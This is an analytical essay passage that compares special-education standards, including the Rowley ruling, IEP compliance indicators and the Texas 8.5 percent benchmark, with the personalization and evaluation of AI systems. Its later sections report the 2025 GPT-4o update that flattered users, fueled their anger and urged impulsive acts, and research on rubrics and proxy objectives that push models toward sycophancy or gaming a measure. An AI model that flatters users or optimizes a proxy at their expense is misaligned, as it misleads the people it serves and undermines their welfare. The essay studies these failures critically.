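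Whether progress was appropriate depends on what the coach did and what the company could have known in January. Marta had said she wanted to learn, and she could realistically have moved from 4 to 8. If the coach mostly gave her finished paragraphs, the company could have foreseen that she would get little practice. Suppose the coach worked with Ines on two checklist items at a time and aimed for 5 by June. That was ambitious given where she started, and the plan was reasonable even though she missed the target by one. If Marta had been on sick leave all spring, her small gain wouldn't count against the coach either.

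The best argument against using a single standard for everybody, such as being able to write a good report without the coach, is in the passage on self-sufficiency in *Rowley* (FindLaw text). Some inspectors could write good reports before they subscribed, so the standard would require nothing of the company for them. Ines might need several years to reach it, even with excellent teaching.

Setting an appropriate target for Ines requires knowing what people who start where she did usually achieve. A company with thousands of users could know this far better than an IEP team does, as long as some of those users regularly write without help.

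### Equal gains or equal results

Equal opportunity is the hardest standard to apply to Marta and Ines, because Ines gained more but Marta writes better. The trial judge's formula in *Rowley* would avoid choosing between improvement and skill by comparing each woman's result with her potential, but nobody knows either woman's potential.

Research on personalized advice provides real figures for a similar problem. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tried to make a model's advice reflect each user's values. They used a questionnaire measuring how much a person cares about 19 values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and dominance. They chose 152 varied profiles, eight for each value, from a representative sample of 959 Americans. They also generated 1,501 situations in which two values conflict, such as a choice between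 a six-month artist's residency and older neighbors who rely on the artist.

Another language model then rated how strongly each piece of advice expressed the relevant values. The score was the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities. It is 1 if the advice puts the values in the same order as the user, 0 if there is no relation, and −1 if the order is reversed.

On the main model, a small version of Llama, the average score rose from 0.13 without personalization to 0.52 with the strongest method. This method combined small adapters, each trained to express one value, with a prompt that named the values most relevant to the user's question. Such a prompt alone scored 0.37, better than the 0.29 for a prompt containing the user's entire profile.

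The gains differed between users. A second model, Qwen3-8B, gave these results for people with different top values:

| User's top value | No personalization | Strongest method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 0.08 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| Dominance | −0.04 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Resources (money and possessions) | −0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Caring | 0.16 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Universal concern | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.51 |

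Users who put dominance first ended with much lower scores than those who put universal concern first, but they gained slightly more. A developer who wanted equal final scores would have to do more for the dominance group, while one who wanted equal gains could argue that this group had already received more than its share. Poole and Jahanbakhsh describe values such as power and achievement as the hardest to steer toward. The final scores fit that description, but users who put resources first gained the most of all 19 groups. They started with lower scores, probably because the model's ordinary advice already leaned toward caring and caution.

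With only eight profiles per group, differences of a few hundredths may be due to chance. People's ratings of the advice correlated only moderately with the rating model's, at 0.48. In a test of the prompting method, people's ratings for the values that the prompt targeted rose only slightly, from 4.44 to 4.62 on a six-point scale. The score also measures only the advice, not its effect on the person who follows it.

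Still, Justice Rehnquist's objection about impossible measurements is weaker here than it was in Amy's case, because a developer can score the same system for every kind of user in an afternoon. The developer still has to decide what should be equal, and better measurement can't settle that. Equal shortfalls and equal results are the same when everyone has the same highest possible score, as with a correlation, but they differ for Marta and Ines because their highest possible scores differ.

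It seems sensible for a developer to use appropriate progress as the standard for each user and to check for equality across groups. The check doesn't guarantee every user the same score, but it can help the developer find a group that the system serves badly by any measure. On Qwen3-8B, the average score rose from 0.10 to 0.59, but users who put achievement first had both the smallest gain and the lowest final score.

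## Following the procedure and benefiting the person

A hearing officer may have to hear several days of evidence to decide whether one child's progress was appropriate. A state with 100,000 plans can't examine each one that way, so its officials mostly check whether the school took the steps the law requires.

Taking the required steps and completing the required documents is procedural compliance. Substantive benefit is a real improvement in the person's skills, situation or welfare. A school can achieve either one without the other:

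| | Owen benefits | Owen doesn't benefit |
|---|---|---|
| **The school follows the procedure** | His team meets on time and writes a measurable goal. The reading group suits him, and he reads much better by December. | His team meets on time and writes a measurable goal. The reading group uses a method that doesn't work for him, and he reads no better. |
| **The school breaks the procedure** | The district finishes his evaluation three weeks late and holds the meeting without a regular teacher. His reading teacher is excellent, and he reads much better. | The district never evaluates him, and he falls further behind. |

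The more often schools comply without benefiting the student, or benefit the student without complying, the less officials can rely on checking the paperwork.

### The case for checking the steps

There is a serious argument for relying on procedure. In *Rowley*, the Supreme Court's majority attributed a version of it to Congress, which it thought had expected schools to produce good plans in most cases if they obeyed the rules for writing them. The argument has three premises:

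1. Outsiders, such as judges and federal officials, can't easily tell whether a plan benefits a child.
2. The people who know the child, mainly parents and teachers, can tell.
3. Fair steps, such as advance notice, a proper evaluation and a meeting that parents can attend, bring these people together and let them act on what they know.

If all this is true, an outsider who wants the plan to benefit the person should check that the procedure was followed and leave the plan's content to the people who meet to write it.

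Outsiders find it hard to judge benefit for one child. A judge who finds reading scores of 48 and 51 in Owen's file can't tell whether he learned anything between the two. Statewide averages are more reliable, and district averages fall in between. Harrison and Sulzberger (2017), in *Back-to-Basics on Part B IEPs and Post-School Outcomes*, warn state officials that a district may have so few school leavers that its figures vary widely from year to year, and that it has no direct comparison group.

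Parents and teachers know things about a child that no outsider does. Owen's mother knows what happens at home when he has to read aloud. But someone can know a child well and still not notice that he should be learning faster. In the mathematics experiment by Fuchs, Fuchs and Hamlett, teachers who measured progress but had no rule for raising goals almost never raised them. The people who know a child may also disagree. Endrew's parents and his school district looked at the same repeated goals and drew opposite conclusions, so an outsider who defers to "those who know the child" still has to decide which of them to believe.

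The weakest premise is that fair procedures let these people act on what they know. A school can hold a meeting after its staff have already made the decision. Even when they haven't, the file can show that a meeting took place but not whether anybody listened. For teenagers, reviewers look for evidence that the school invited the student to the meeting. A letter in the file is enough, whether or not the student took part.

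The steps also take time. If a teacher spends an hour documenting Owen's reading group, she has one less hour to teach it. According to *The promises and pitfalls of mandating racial equity in special education*, IDEA gradually gained so many rules that educators and caregivers had to develop legal knowledge and complex systems of their own, and compliance came to matter more than children's needs.

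These objections don't refute the argument, but they make its conclusion depend on evidence. Compliance is worth checking if compliant plans tend to help children more than noncompliant ones.

### When a broken rule matters

The law has to decide what happens when a school breaks a rule and the child does well anyway. Congress settled this in 2004, largely by adopting a test that several appeals courts already used. The rule is in section 1415(f)(3)(E) of title 20 of the U.S. Code. A hearing officer must generally decide on substantive grounds whether the child received a free appropriate public education (FAPE). A procedural violation amounts to a denial of FAPE only if it did at least one of the following:

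- impeded the child's right to FAPE
- significantly impeded the parents' opportunity to take part in decisions about the child's education
- deprived the child of educational benefits

Suppose the district takes 81 days to evaluate Owen instead of 60. If his reading group starts in January, as it would have without the delay, he misses no teaching and his parents would probably lose on this point. If the delay pushes the start back to April, he misses three months of teaching, which could count as a loss of educational benefits.

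Now suppose the evaluation is on time but the district won't show his mother the test results until after the meeting. Owen gets the same reading group and makes the same progress, but his mother has no basis for questioning the plan at the meeting. A hearing officer could find a denial of FAPE on that ground alone, without evidence that Owen would have learned more.

The condition about impeding the child's right to FAPE is close to circular, since it defines a denial of FAPE partly by interference with the right to it. It makes the most sense for errors that keep a child from getting a plan at all, such as failing to evaluate them.

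Even if the late evaluation did Owen no harm, his parents could get an order about deadlines, because the statute allows the hearing officer to order the district to follow the procedure. Since *Rowley*, courts have asked both whether the school followed the procedures and whether the plan offers enough, so a school that followed every procedure can still lose if its plan is inadequate.

This seems a fair compromise, because it discourages lawsuits over trivial errors without allowing schools to shut parents out. But families often have to show what a child would have learned if the school had followed the rules. If nobody measured Owen's reading during the fall, his parents would struggle to prove that the delay set him back. A district with poor records may therefore find it easier to call its mistakes harmless.

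### Do compliant plans lead to better lives?

The federal government has collected data that bear directly on this question. A measure called Indicator 13 gives the percentage of students aged 16 and over whose plans meet the requirements on preparing for life after school. As Harrison and Sulzberger present it, a reviewer asks eight questions:

- Are there appropriate measurable goals for life after school?
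- Does the team update them every year?
- Did the team base them on an age-appropriate assessment?
- Does the plan include services that will help the student reach them?
- Does it include suitable courses?
- Do the annual goals relate to the student's need for these services?
- Is there evidence that the school invited the student to the meeting?
- If an outside agency should be involved, is there evidence that the school invited it, with consent?

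The federal target is 100 percent. SPIN Hawaii's *Secondary Transition* (2024) reports that Hawaii and 27 other states use an eight-part checklist, and that a plan fails if it misses any one part. This makes the measure stricter than it looks. If schools got each part right in 97 percent of plans, and mistakes on different parts were unrelated, only about 78 percent of plans (0.97⁸) would pass.

A reviewer can answer most of these questions from the file, but the answers don't show whether the student later found a job. Indicator 14 gives the percentages of former students who were in higher education, in other training or at work within a year of leaving school. To count as competitive employment, a job must pay at least the minimum wage, be in a setting with people who don't have disabilities, average 20 hours a week and last 90 days.

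SPIN Hawaii also tells families that students whose plans meet the Indicator 13 requirements are more likely to do well after school. Gaumer Erickson, Noonan and colleagues (2013) tested this claim in *The Impact of IDEA Indicator 13 Compliance on Postsecondary Outcomes*. They write that experts and service providers had assumed it for years without testing it. They used reviews of 2,123 plans from 352 school districts in Missouri and a survey of 4,994 graduates who had had IEPs. In districts where more plans complied, a larger percentage of graduates had completed a semester of college or a career training program, and the relationship was statistically significant.

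A statistically significant relationship can still be weak. With 352 districts, a correlation of 0.11 is enough to reach the usual 5 percent threshold, but it would account for only about 1 percent of the variation between districts. But the study averaged six plans and 14 graduates per district, and samples that small add noise, which tends to make a relationship look weaker than it is.

The relationship may also have a different cause. A well-run district with experienced staff might complete its forms correctly and prepare students well for college, even if the forms contribute nothing. At least 2,871 of the surveyed graduates had no plan among those reviewed, so the comparison is between districts and can't link each student's plan to what happened to her afterward.

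The Missouri study found no significant relationship between compliance and employment, as *Impact and Policy Implications of Transition Education Practices* (2025) points out. Perhaps a good plan helps more with college, where much of the difficulty is in courses, applications and deadlines, than with a job, which also depends on local employers. Gaumer Erickson and colleagues concluded that improving outcomes may require other approaches and indicators. Their results give some evidence that compliance goes with benefit, but far too little for officials to measure only compliance and assume that students benefit.

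### Rating states on results

The U.S. Department of Education faced the same problem on a larger scale. Each year it rates how well every state carries out IDEA. From 2007 to 2013 it based these ratings only on compliance, according to *Results Driven Accountability* (2018) by The Advocacy Institute, a disability organization. In the institute's chart of 60 states and territories, the number that "meet requirements" rose from 9 to 40 over those years.

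Children's results did not rise with compliance. Luster and Coulter (2012), in *The Story of IDEA Compliance and Results*, compared national averages for 2009–10 and 2010–11 and found graduation rates and test scores flat or slightly lower. Five states had at least 94.5 percent compliance on all five indicators they examined: Alabama, Kansas, New Mexico, Oklahoma and Virginia. Of these, only Oklahoma was also at or above the national average on all five measures of results.

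Only one of the five highly compliant states reached that standard for results, but only two of the other 45 did, North Dakota and Texas, so the highly compliant states reached it more often. These numbers are too small to prove anything in either direction. Three states picked at random from the 50 would include at least one of the five compliant states about 28 percent of the time. The flat national averages are better evidence that more compliance had not brought better results, although two years is a short period and Luster and Coulter call their study preliminary.

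Melody Musgrove, who directed the federal special education office, had expressed a similar view in a 2013 speech, saying that compliance had improved but "we were not seeing that same type of improvement" in reading, math, graduation or life after school (Samuels, 2014, *Ed. Dept. Releases Results of New Special Education Evaluation Process*). In 2014 the Education Department began evaluating states on student results as well as compliance, which it called "results-driven accountability". The number of states that met requirements fell from 39 to 15.

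The drop was that large because the department had changed what it was rating, not because of anything that happened in schools. For example, a state that earned 94 percent of the compliance points and 55 percent of the results points would have looked excellent when only compliance counted. The new rules, set out in the U.S. Department of Education's *How the Department Made Determinations* (2014), averaged the two percentages and required at least 80. With the same teachers and children, this state would score 74.5 and be rated "needs assistance".

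The choice of results also matters. Texas was one of the three states with consistently good results in Luster and Coulter's analysis, but in 2014 it was rated "needs intervention", a category below "needs assistance". This is probably partly because Luster and Coulter looked at scores on each state's own tests, graduation, time in regular classes and a survey of parents, while the new ratings added a national test and left out the survey and time in regular classes.

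### How the scoring works in 2026

The department still gives compliance and results equal weight:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{compliance points earned}}{\text{compliance points available}}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{results points earned}}{\text{results points available}}\right)$$

A state generally "meets requirements" if its compliance and results percentages average 80 or more, "needs assistance" if they average 60 to 80, and "needs intervention" if they average below 60. Massachusetts, for example, earned 16 of 22 compliance points and 18 of 20 results points, according to the U.S. Department of Education's *FFY2024 IDEA Part B Determination Enclosure and Letter* (2026). Its percentages of 72.7 and 90 average to 81.4, so it met requirements, though it would have fallen well short on compliance alone.

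The U.S. Department of Education's *How the Department Made Determinations* (2026) lists what earns the results points. The national test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP).

| Results points in 2026 | Available |
|---|---|
| Children with disabilities take the state's tests | 4 |
| Children with disabilities take the NAEP | 4 |
| They score at the "basic" level or above on the NAEP, compared with other states | 8 |
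| They graduate and don't drop out, compared with other states | 4 |

Eight of the 20 points are for getting children to sit a test. This matters because schools once left many of them out, but it is closer to following the procedure than to benefiting the child. Only the other 12 points, which are 60 percent of the results half and 30 percent of the total score, depend on what children achieved.

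The formula still favors procedure, most clearly in preparation for adult life. Indicator 13 is worth 2 of the 22 compliance points, so a state can gain up to 4.5 percentage points if its plans pass the checklist. Indicator 14 isn't in the formula, so a state would gain nothing directly even if every former student had a job or a college place.

All 12 achievement points come from ranking the states. On each of six measures, the top third gets 2 points, the middle third 1 and the bottom third none. A state in the bottom third on all six can't score above 70 percent, even with perfect compliance and full participation in the tests. Every state could reach 85 percent if each were in the top third on two measures, the middle third on two and the bottom third on two. The Advocacy Institute's *How the States Stack Up* (2026) therefore goes slightly too far in concluding that it is "mathematically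 impossible" for every state to meet requirements. But states that do badly in reading usually do badly in math too, so in practice some will always fail.

Ranking also makes the number of states and territories that meet requirements nearly useless as a measure of progress. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Education (2026) found that 21 of the 60 met requirements (20 states and the Marshall Islands), the same number as in The Advocacy Institute's chart for 2014. The institute argued in 2018 that the flat count showed that results-driven accountability had failed, but ranking would have kept the count about as flat even if children everywhere had been reading much better.

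The cutoffs that the department used for its rankings are more informative. They show what percentage of children with disabilities had to reach the basic level on the NAEP for a state to be in the top third:

| Test | 2014 ratings | 2026 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth-grade reading | 30% | 26% |
| Eighth-grade reading | 38% | 31% |
| Fourth-grade math | 58% | 46% |
| Eighth-grade math | 34% | 23% |

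A state could therefore earn full points for math in 2026 with a result that would have put it in the bottom third in 2014. The decline doesn't prove that counting results did harm, because the pandemic closed schools in between and the mix of children who take the test may have changed. But a parent who saw only that 21 states and territories met requirements in both years would not know that scores had dropped.

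### Consent, memory and obedience

Developers of personalized AI also have procedures that are easy to document. No source compares them with IEP compliance, so the comparison here is an inference. Marta's writing coach may show her a consent screen before it uses her drafts, and may let her see and delete what it has stored about her. Its developer may test whether the underlying model follows users' stated preferences.

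| What the developer can document | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| Marta accepted the consent screen | Whether she read it, and whether using her drafts helps her |
| She can view and delete what the coach remembers | Whether she ever does, and whether the memory improves her writing |
| The model follows stated preferences on a benchmark | Whether following them is good for her |

The three-premise argument is weaker here than in special education. One premise holds, because a company can't easily tell from outside whether Marta benefits. She may be better able to tell, but she has no teacher or colleague beside her to notice what she misses. The consent screen appears when she is alone and wants to get started, so it doesn't bring anyone together. Memory controls are more useful because they let Marta correct a false statement about herself, much as a parent can correct the description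 of a child's present levels.

Preference-following benchmarks can be demanding. *Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces RealPref, a benchmark with 100 invented users who have 13 preferences each. Ten of a user's preferences come up in earlier conversations. The user might state one outright, mention it in passing, hint at it through a metaphor or a complaint, or reveal it only through experiences spread over several conversations. The other three never come up, but a model could infer them. For example, someone who buys cruelty-free cosmetics for environmental reasons may also want natural cleaning products.

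Guo and colleagues then add unrelated conversations, extending the history to as many as 247,000 tokens (word fragments). They follow this with a question whose best answer depends on the preference. A judging model grades open answers from 1 to 5 on whether they show awareness of the preference, fit it and are helpful. The tested models did worse as histories grew longer and preferences became less explicit. They also had trouble applying a preference to a new subject.

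RealPref also has a multiple-choice version, but it turned out to be too easy to pass without remembering anything about the user. For example, if a user who dislikes seafood asks where to eat and three of the four options are seafood restaurants, a model can pick the odd one out. Guo and colleagues suspected this and added questions that present one option and ask whether it suits the user. Scores on these were closer to chance. A checklist has a similar weakness when a school can satisfy it with standard sentences that could describe any student.

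The awareness grade depends on whether an answer mentions the preference it uses. A coach could score well by telling Marta, "Since you want to learn to write these yourself, here is a finished paragraph to study." RealPref grades fit separately, and that grade should be low for this answer. But neither grade measures whether she writes better in June, and RealPref's users are invented, so they have no real outcomes to measure.

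Such benchmarks are still worth running, because if the coach forgets that Marta wants to learn, it will probably serve that aim badly. But a good score doesn't necessarily mean that users benefit. In the UK AI Security Institute's trial, personal information made people more likely to follow a model's advice but left them no better off than the hobby group.

A developer could test this with the same kind of randomized trial that would compare rewards, using versions of the coach that differ in how well they follow preferences. The Missouri researchers couldn't run such a trial because they couldn't assign students to compliant and noncompliant districts.

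### A say, whatever the outcome

The case for procedure has so far rested on its results, but its defenders also argue that people are entitled to a say in decisions about their own or their children's lives, even if the outcome would have been the same without it. Owen's mother has a legitimate complaint if the district hides his test results from her, even if he reads well in December. The 2004 rule accordingly treats serious interference with parents' participation as a separate ground from loss of educational benefit.

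The same is true of AI. If Marta deletes a memory and the coach secretly keeps using it, the company has wronged her even if that improves her writing. A developer could borrow the statute's distinctions when it reviews its own mistakes. If a link in a consent notice is broken but nobody would have chosen differently if it had worked, the company should fix the link. If a deletion button doesn't work, the company has taken away users' control and shouldn't excuse itself by showing that they were satisfied with the product.

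This reply is correct, but it only defends procedures that give people a say, and an invitation in a student's file doesn't do that by itself. *Impact and Policy Implications of Transition Education Practices* offers some evidence of the gap between following the procedure and involving the student, from a survey of special educators in 36 districts of a southwestern state. Districts that reported more student involvement in IEP meetings had more former students in work or further education, but their scores on the Indicator 13 checklist were not reliably different from those of other districts.

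That finding is tentative because the comparison included only about 20 districts, the educators described their own practice, and the outcomes came from students who had left before the survey. Students who speak up in meetings may also have found jobs anyway. Even so, the finding suggests that a reviewer should check what the student said at the meeting as well as whether the school sent the letter.

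Giving a person a say can also conflict with benefiting her. Marta may delete everything the coach has stored about her, and it may then give her worse advice. Owen's mother may refuse the reading group. There are good reasons to respect both decisions, but the company can't cite Marta's deletion as evidence that it is serving her well, and the district can't count a signed refusal as progress in reading.

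To test whether its controls give people a say, a company could ask a few hundred users what the coach has stored about them, then ask them to change one item and see whether they can. If most can't name anything it has stored, they consented to something they knew very little about.

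## How a written goal drifts from the person's benefit

Drift is a growing gap between success on a written objective and benefit to the person. It can happen even when a user knows exactly what her coach has stored about her, or when a child's parents attended every meeting. People choose a measure because it usually rises when the person is doing better, but after months of teaching or training toward it, the measure can rise without the person doing better.

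The general warning goes by the name of Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart, an economist who was writing about British monetary policy in 1975. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. It doesn't explain why this happens, and different causes need different repairs. Five matter for goals written for one person:

| Cause of drift | School example | AI example |
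|---|---|---|
| Noise in the measure | A teacher times Owen once with each of five reading methods and keeps the one with the best score | A developer tests many prompts and keeps the one that happened to score best |
| Benefits the measure omits | Owen reads faster but still skips his science worksheets | A recommender raises watch time while its users' community gets worse |
| A goal set low | Owen's team aims for 60 words a minute instead of 85 | A company counts one extra checklist item as success for Marta |
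| A goal never revised | Endrew's plans repeat goals he has already failed to reach | An assistant keeps following a preference that its user has dropped |
| Someone or something learns to please the measurer | Texas districts keep children out of special education to improve a score | GPT-4o learns to flatter |

### Picking a winner from noisy scores

Suppose the developer of Marta's writing coach wants to find the style of feedback that helps her most, and scores ten styles by her ratings. Each score $S$ is the style's true benefit $B$ plus independent noise $N$. Both have a mean of zero, so a benefit of zero is that of an average style. Their variances are $V$ and $E$. If both follow normal distributions, the expected benefit of a style with score $S$ is

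$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid S] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(B,S)}{\operatorname{Var}(S)}\,S = \frac{V}{V+E}\,S$$

The covariance is just $V$, because the noise has nothing to do with the benefit, and the variance of the score is $V+E$. Let $V$ be 1 and let a single rating have a noise variance of 4. Averaging $n$ ratings cuts the noise variance to $4/n$:

| Ratings per style | $V/(V+E)$ | Expected score of the best of ten | Its expected true benefit |
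|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 1.4 |

When a developer has less data, the top-rated option tends to look better but benefit the person less. Personalization is especially prone to this problem because one person supplies few ratings.

Searching more styles widens the gap between score and benefit. With four ratings each, the best of 100 styles has an expected score of 3.5 and an expected benefit of 1.8, so the score overstates the benefit by 1.8 instead of 1.1. The benefit still rises, so this kind of noise inflates the score without making the choice harmful. But this result depends on the normal distribution. If a few styles get scores that are far too high, a wide search will tend to pick them.

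In *SAGE* (2026), for example, an AI agent searches for better prompts. The true effects of the candidate prompts had a standard deviation of about 1.9 percentage points, and each measurement had a standard error of about 3.1. The formula gives a factor of 0.28. The average candidate improved results by 1 point, so a candidate with a measured gain of 6 points would probably have a true gain of about 2.4.

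The usual correction is to pull each score toward the average by this factor, a method that *Valuing Winners* (2026) traces to Smith and Winkler. If every option has the same amount of data, the correction lowers the developer's expectations without changing the ranking. It can change which option ranks first when the amounts differ. A style that scored 2.0 on a single rating has an expected benefit of 0.4, while one that scored 1.0 over 16 ratings has an expected benefit of 0.8.

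### Borrowing other people's data

Marta will never rate every style 16 times. But the company has thousands of other users, and what helps them is evidence about what would help her.

Suppose that 0.7 of the variance in benefit is common to everybody and 0.3 is specific to each person. With enough users, the company can learn the common part almost exactly, which leaves a variance of 0.3 in its estimate of Marta's benefit. If it used only her ratings, the remaining variance would be $VE/(V+E)$, which is 0.5 after four ratings per style and 0.2 after 16. Other people's data therefore predict her benefit better than her own do until she has rated each style about ten times. If the company starts with the common part and adjusts it using her four ratings per style, the remaining variance is only 0.23, lower than with either source alone.

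Reward models with shared components and personal weights borrow data in this way. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) builds on one such design. *PerSPL* (2026) also uses unrated responses. Its model predicts which ones each user would prefer and is then trained on those predictions.

The combined estimate has the smallest average error over all users, but its errors are concentrated among those who differ most from the rest. With four ratings, it moves only 23 percent of the way (0.3/1.3) from the average user toward the estimate from Marta's own ratings. That is fine if she is typical. But if a style's benefit to her is 1.5 lower than its benefit to the average user, the combined estimate will on average put it only 0.35 lower, and the coach will keep offering her something that doesn't suit her.

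A developer could find these people using the "support rate" from *PAFO* (2026), which is how often other users agree with one user's preferences. If predictions get much worse as the support rate falls, pooling the data is helping the majority and hurting everyone else.

An overall average can hide this completely. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two invented groups of equal size, where 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two figures correctly predicts the overall share of 50 percent but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group. Checking smaller groups would expose the error, but each group must have enough people for a reliable estimate, which brings back the problem of noise. Schools face the same choice with tables of typical reading growth. Such a table is a sensible starting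 point for Owen but may be a very poor one for a child with a rare condition.

### What the measure leaves out

No amount of data repairs an omission. A thousand perfectly accurate timings wouldn't show whether Owen can learn science from a worksheet.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about what happens when a system pursues an incomplete objective for a long time. Their model has these assumptions:

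- A person cares about $L$ attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is better.
- The system's objective, the proxy, counts only $J$ of them, where $J < L$, and rises with each one it counts.
- Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible value.
- The system keeps improving the proxy until it gets as high as it can go.

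The first result is that if the world settles into a final state, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its lowest value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on a counted attribute, and raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

This may be harmless if the minimum isn't so bad. The main theorem requires two further conditions. Roughly, going far enough in any direction must lead to a world that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall very low. Then the system eventually pushes the person's welfare below any given level. The first condition typically holds because of diminishing returns, since each further gain in a counted attribute is worth less and takes at least as many resources.

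Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the resource limit is that their squares can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and quality. Suppose that those two start at 1, that diversity and well-being start at 7, and that nothing can fall below zero:

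| Stage | Revenue and quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

In the first half, the proxy and the true utility rise together, and a designer who checked then would conclude that the proxy works. In the second half, the proxy gains another 4.1 while true utility loses 5.9. The loss is modest because the attributes here cannot fall below zero, whereas the unlimited losses in the theorem require attributes that can fall much further.

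How far the theorem applies to one user is debatable. Producing a good report and learning to write one compete for Marta's time at eleven at night, but up to a point she may also learn from reading good reports. Her skill can't fall without limit, and she can cancel her subscription long before the coach reaches any extreme. The theorem is therefore a poor forecast of what will happen to her, but it does undermine the common argument that an objective must be sound because users have benefited from it so far.

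### Low goals and old goals

When a goal is too low, even people who measure carefully can miss a problem. Owen got an extra weekly session because he had gained only three words in two months and his target required about eight. If his team had aimed for 60 words instead of 85, he would have needed fewer than three, and nobody would have had a reason to act. Similarly, a company that counted one extra checklist item as success for Marta could reach its target through a lucky report and never examine what the coach was doing. Lower targets make both the school and the company look better, so this drift can continue even when nobody is careless.

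A goal that is right when someone writes it can also be wrong a year later. The people reviewing Endrew's plans at least had his old goals in front of them. An AI system may have no such review, and its memory can keep an old wish indefinitely.

*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with invented conversations in which a user's preference changes. When the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash read the whole conversation, it followed the outdated preference in 16 percent of cases. When it instead relied on one of seven memory systems, which store extracts and look them up later, it did so in 22 to 49 percent of cases, depending on the system. Even when a memory system found the new preference, the model could still answer incorrectly. With a smaller model, one memory system retrieved both the old and the new preference in 99 percent of cases, but the model answered correctly in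 only 24 percent of those.

### Texas and the 8.5 percent benchmark

Starting in 2004, the Texas Education Agency scored every school district on the percentage of its students in special education. In 2016, a district earned the best level, 0, if the figure was 8.5 percent or less, so a district that served no children with disabilities would have earned it. Higher percentages earned levels 1 to 3, with level 3 starting just above 15 percent.

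According to the U.S. Department of Education (2018), the share of Texas students in special education fell from 11.6 percent in 2004 to 8.6 percent in 2016. Between the 2003–04 and 2016–17 school years, total enrollment grew by about a million, while the number of children in special education fell from 509,401 to 477,281. If the share had stayed the same, about 150,000 more children would have been in special education. Texas had started fairly close to the national average, which Associated Press (2016) reported was roughly 13 percent.

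Districts faced less pressure than these numbers suggest. The state said that only level 3 could bring intervention by itself, and that level 2 counted only if a district had other problems. But staff in some districts still aimed for 8.5 percent because they expected less monitoring if they reached it.

The Houston Chronicle exposed the benchmark in September 2016. Federal officials then held hearings in five cities and visited 12 districts. Some districts' improvement plans listed specific steps to reduce the percentage, although the officials found no evidence that those districts had been referring or accepting children wrongly. Schools also kept struggling children in general support programs, sometimes for years, instead of evaluating them. Education Week described a child with Down syndrome whose school at first refused him services because he could read at grade level, and a legally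 blind child who didn't qualify because she could hold a page close enough to her face to read it.

In January 2018 the department found that Texas had violated IDEA by failing to make sure that districts identified and evaluated all children with disabilities, to make a free appropriate public education available to them, and to supervise its districts. It also concluded that the benchmark had caused the fall to 8.6 percent. Its letter doesn't compare Texas with other states, so some of the fall may have had other causes, but the districts' own plans leave little doubt that the benchmark caused much of it.

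Education Week (2018) reported that state officials at first denied that the benchmark had kept anyone from getting services. Texas had already dropped the benchmark by the time of the federal finding, and a May 2017 state law prohibited judging districts solely by how many children they serve. Dropping the benchmark didn't undo the harm. When the U.S. Department of Education later followed up, none of the districts whose staff it interviewed reported giving children extra services to make up for late evaluations.

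The percentage might have helped identify districts that placed children in special education too readily, but it became useless for that once districts started managing it.

### The update that flattered people

An AI system can learn to please whoever measures its performance, even if no one intends it to. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic: it flattered users and agreed with them when it shouldn't have. It also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. On Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

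OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made its model more flattering. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It also said that memory can make flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

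The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations despite the problem, and the small group of users who tried it in advance seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no formal test for flattery that could delay a release. The company released the model based on the users' reactions and later described this decision as "the wrong call." OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, so the drift came from how the company measured the model's behavior rather than from the written goal.

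The company is describing its own mistake, and it gives no figures on how much each change contributed. Thumbs-up ratings may have mattered less than is commonly thought. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections of human judgments about AI answers. In two of them, people preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points. In the third, which sampled people in five countries, the difference was 1.5 points. Much of the preference for agreement appeared where the user was right, and rewarding agreement with a correct claim doesn't teach flattery.

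Written scoring criteria can themselves push a model toward flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write rubrics for 20 admirable values, without mentioning flattery. Its rubric for supportiveness rewarded answers that "validate their views" and penalized those that challenge the user. The researchers then trained copies of a small model on each rubric and on its opposite. Copies trained on the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9 percent of test cases, compared with 36.9 percent for those trained on the opposites. The gap is small, but the effect went in the same direction for all 20 values. The researchers had picked values likely to produce it, and with 20 randomly chosen values it went in both directions. With a personal rubric, a user who asks for a supportive coach may get one that grades itself on never contradicting her.

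### Does knowing the user make flattery worse?

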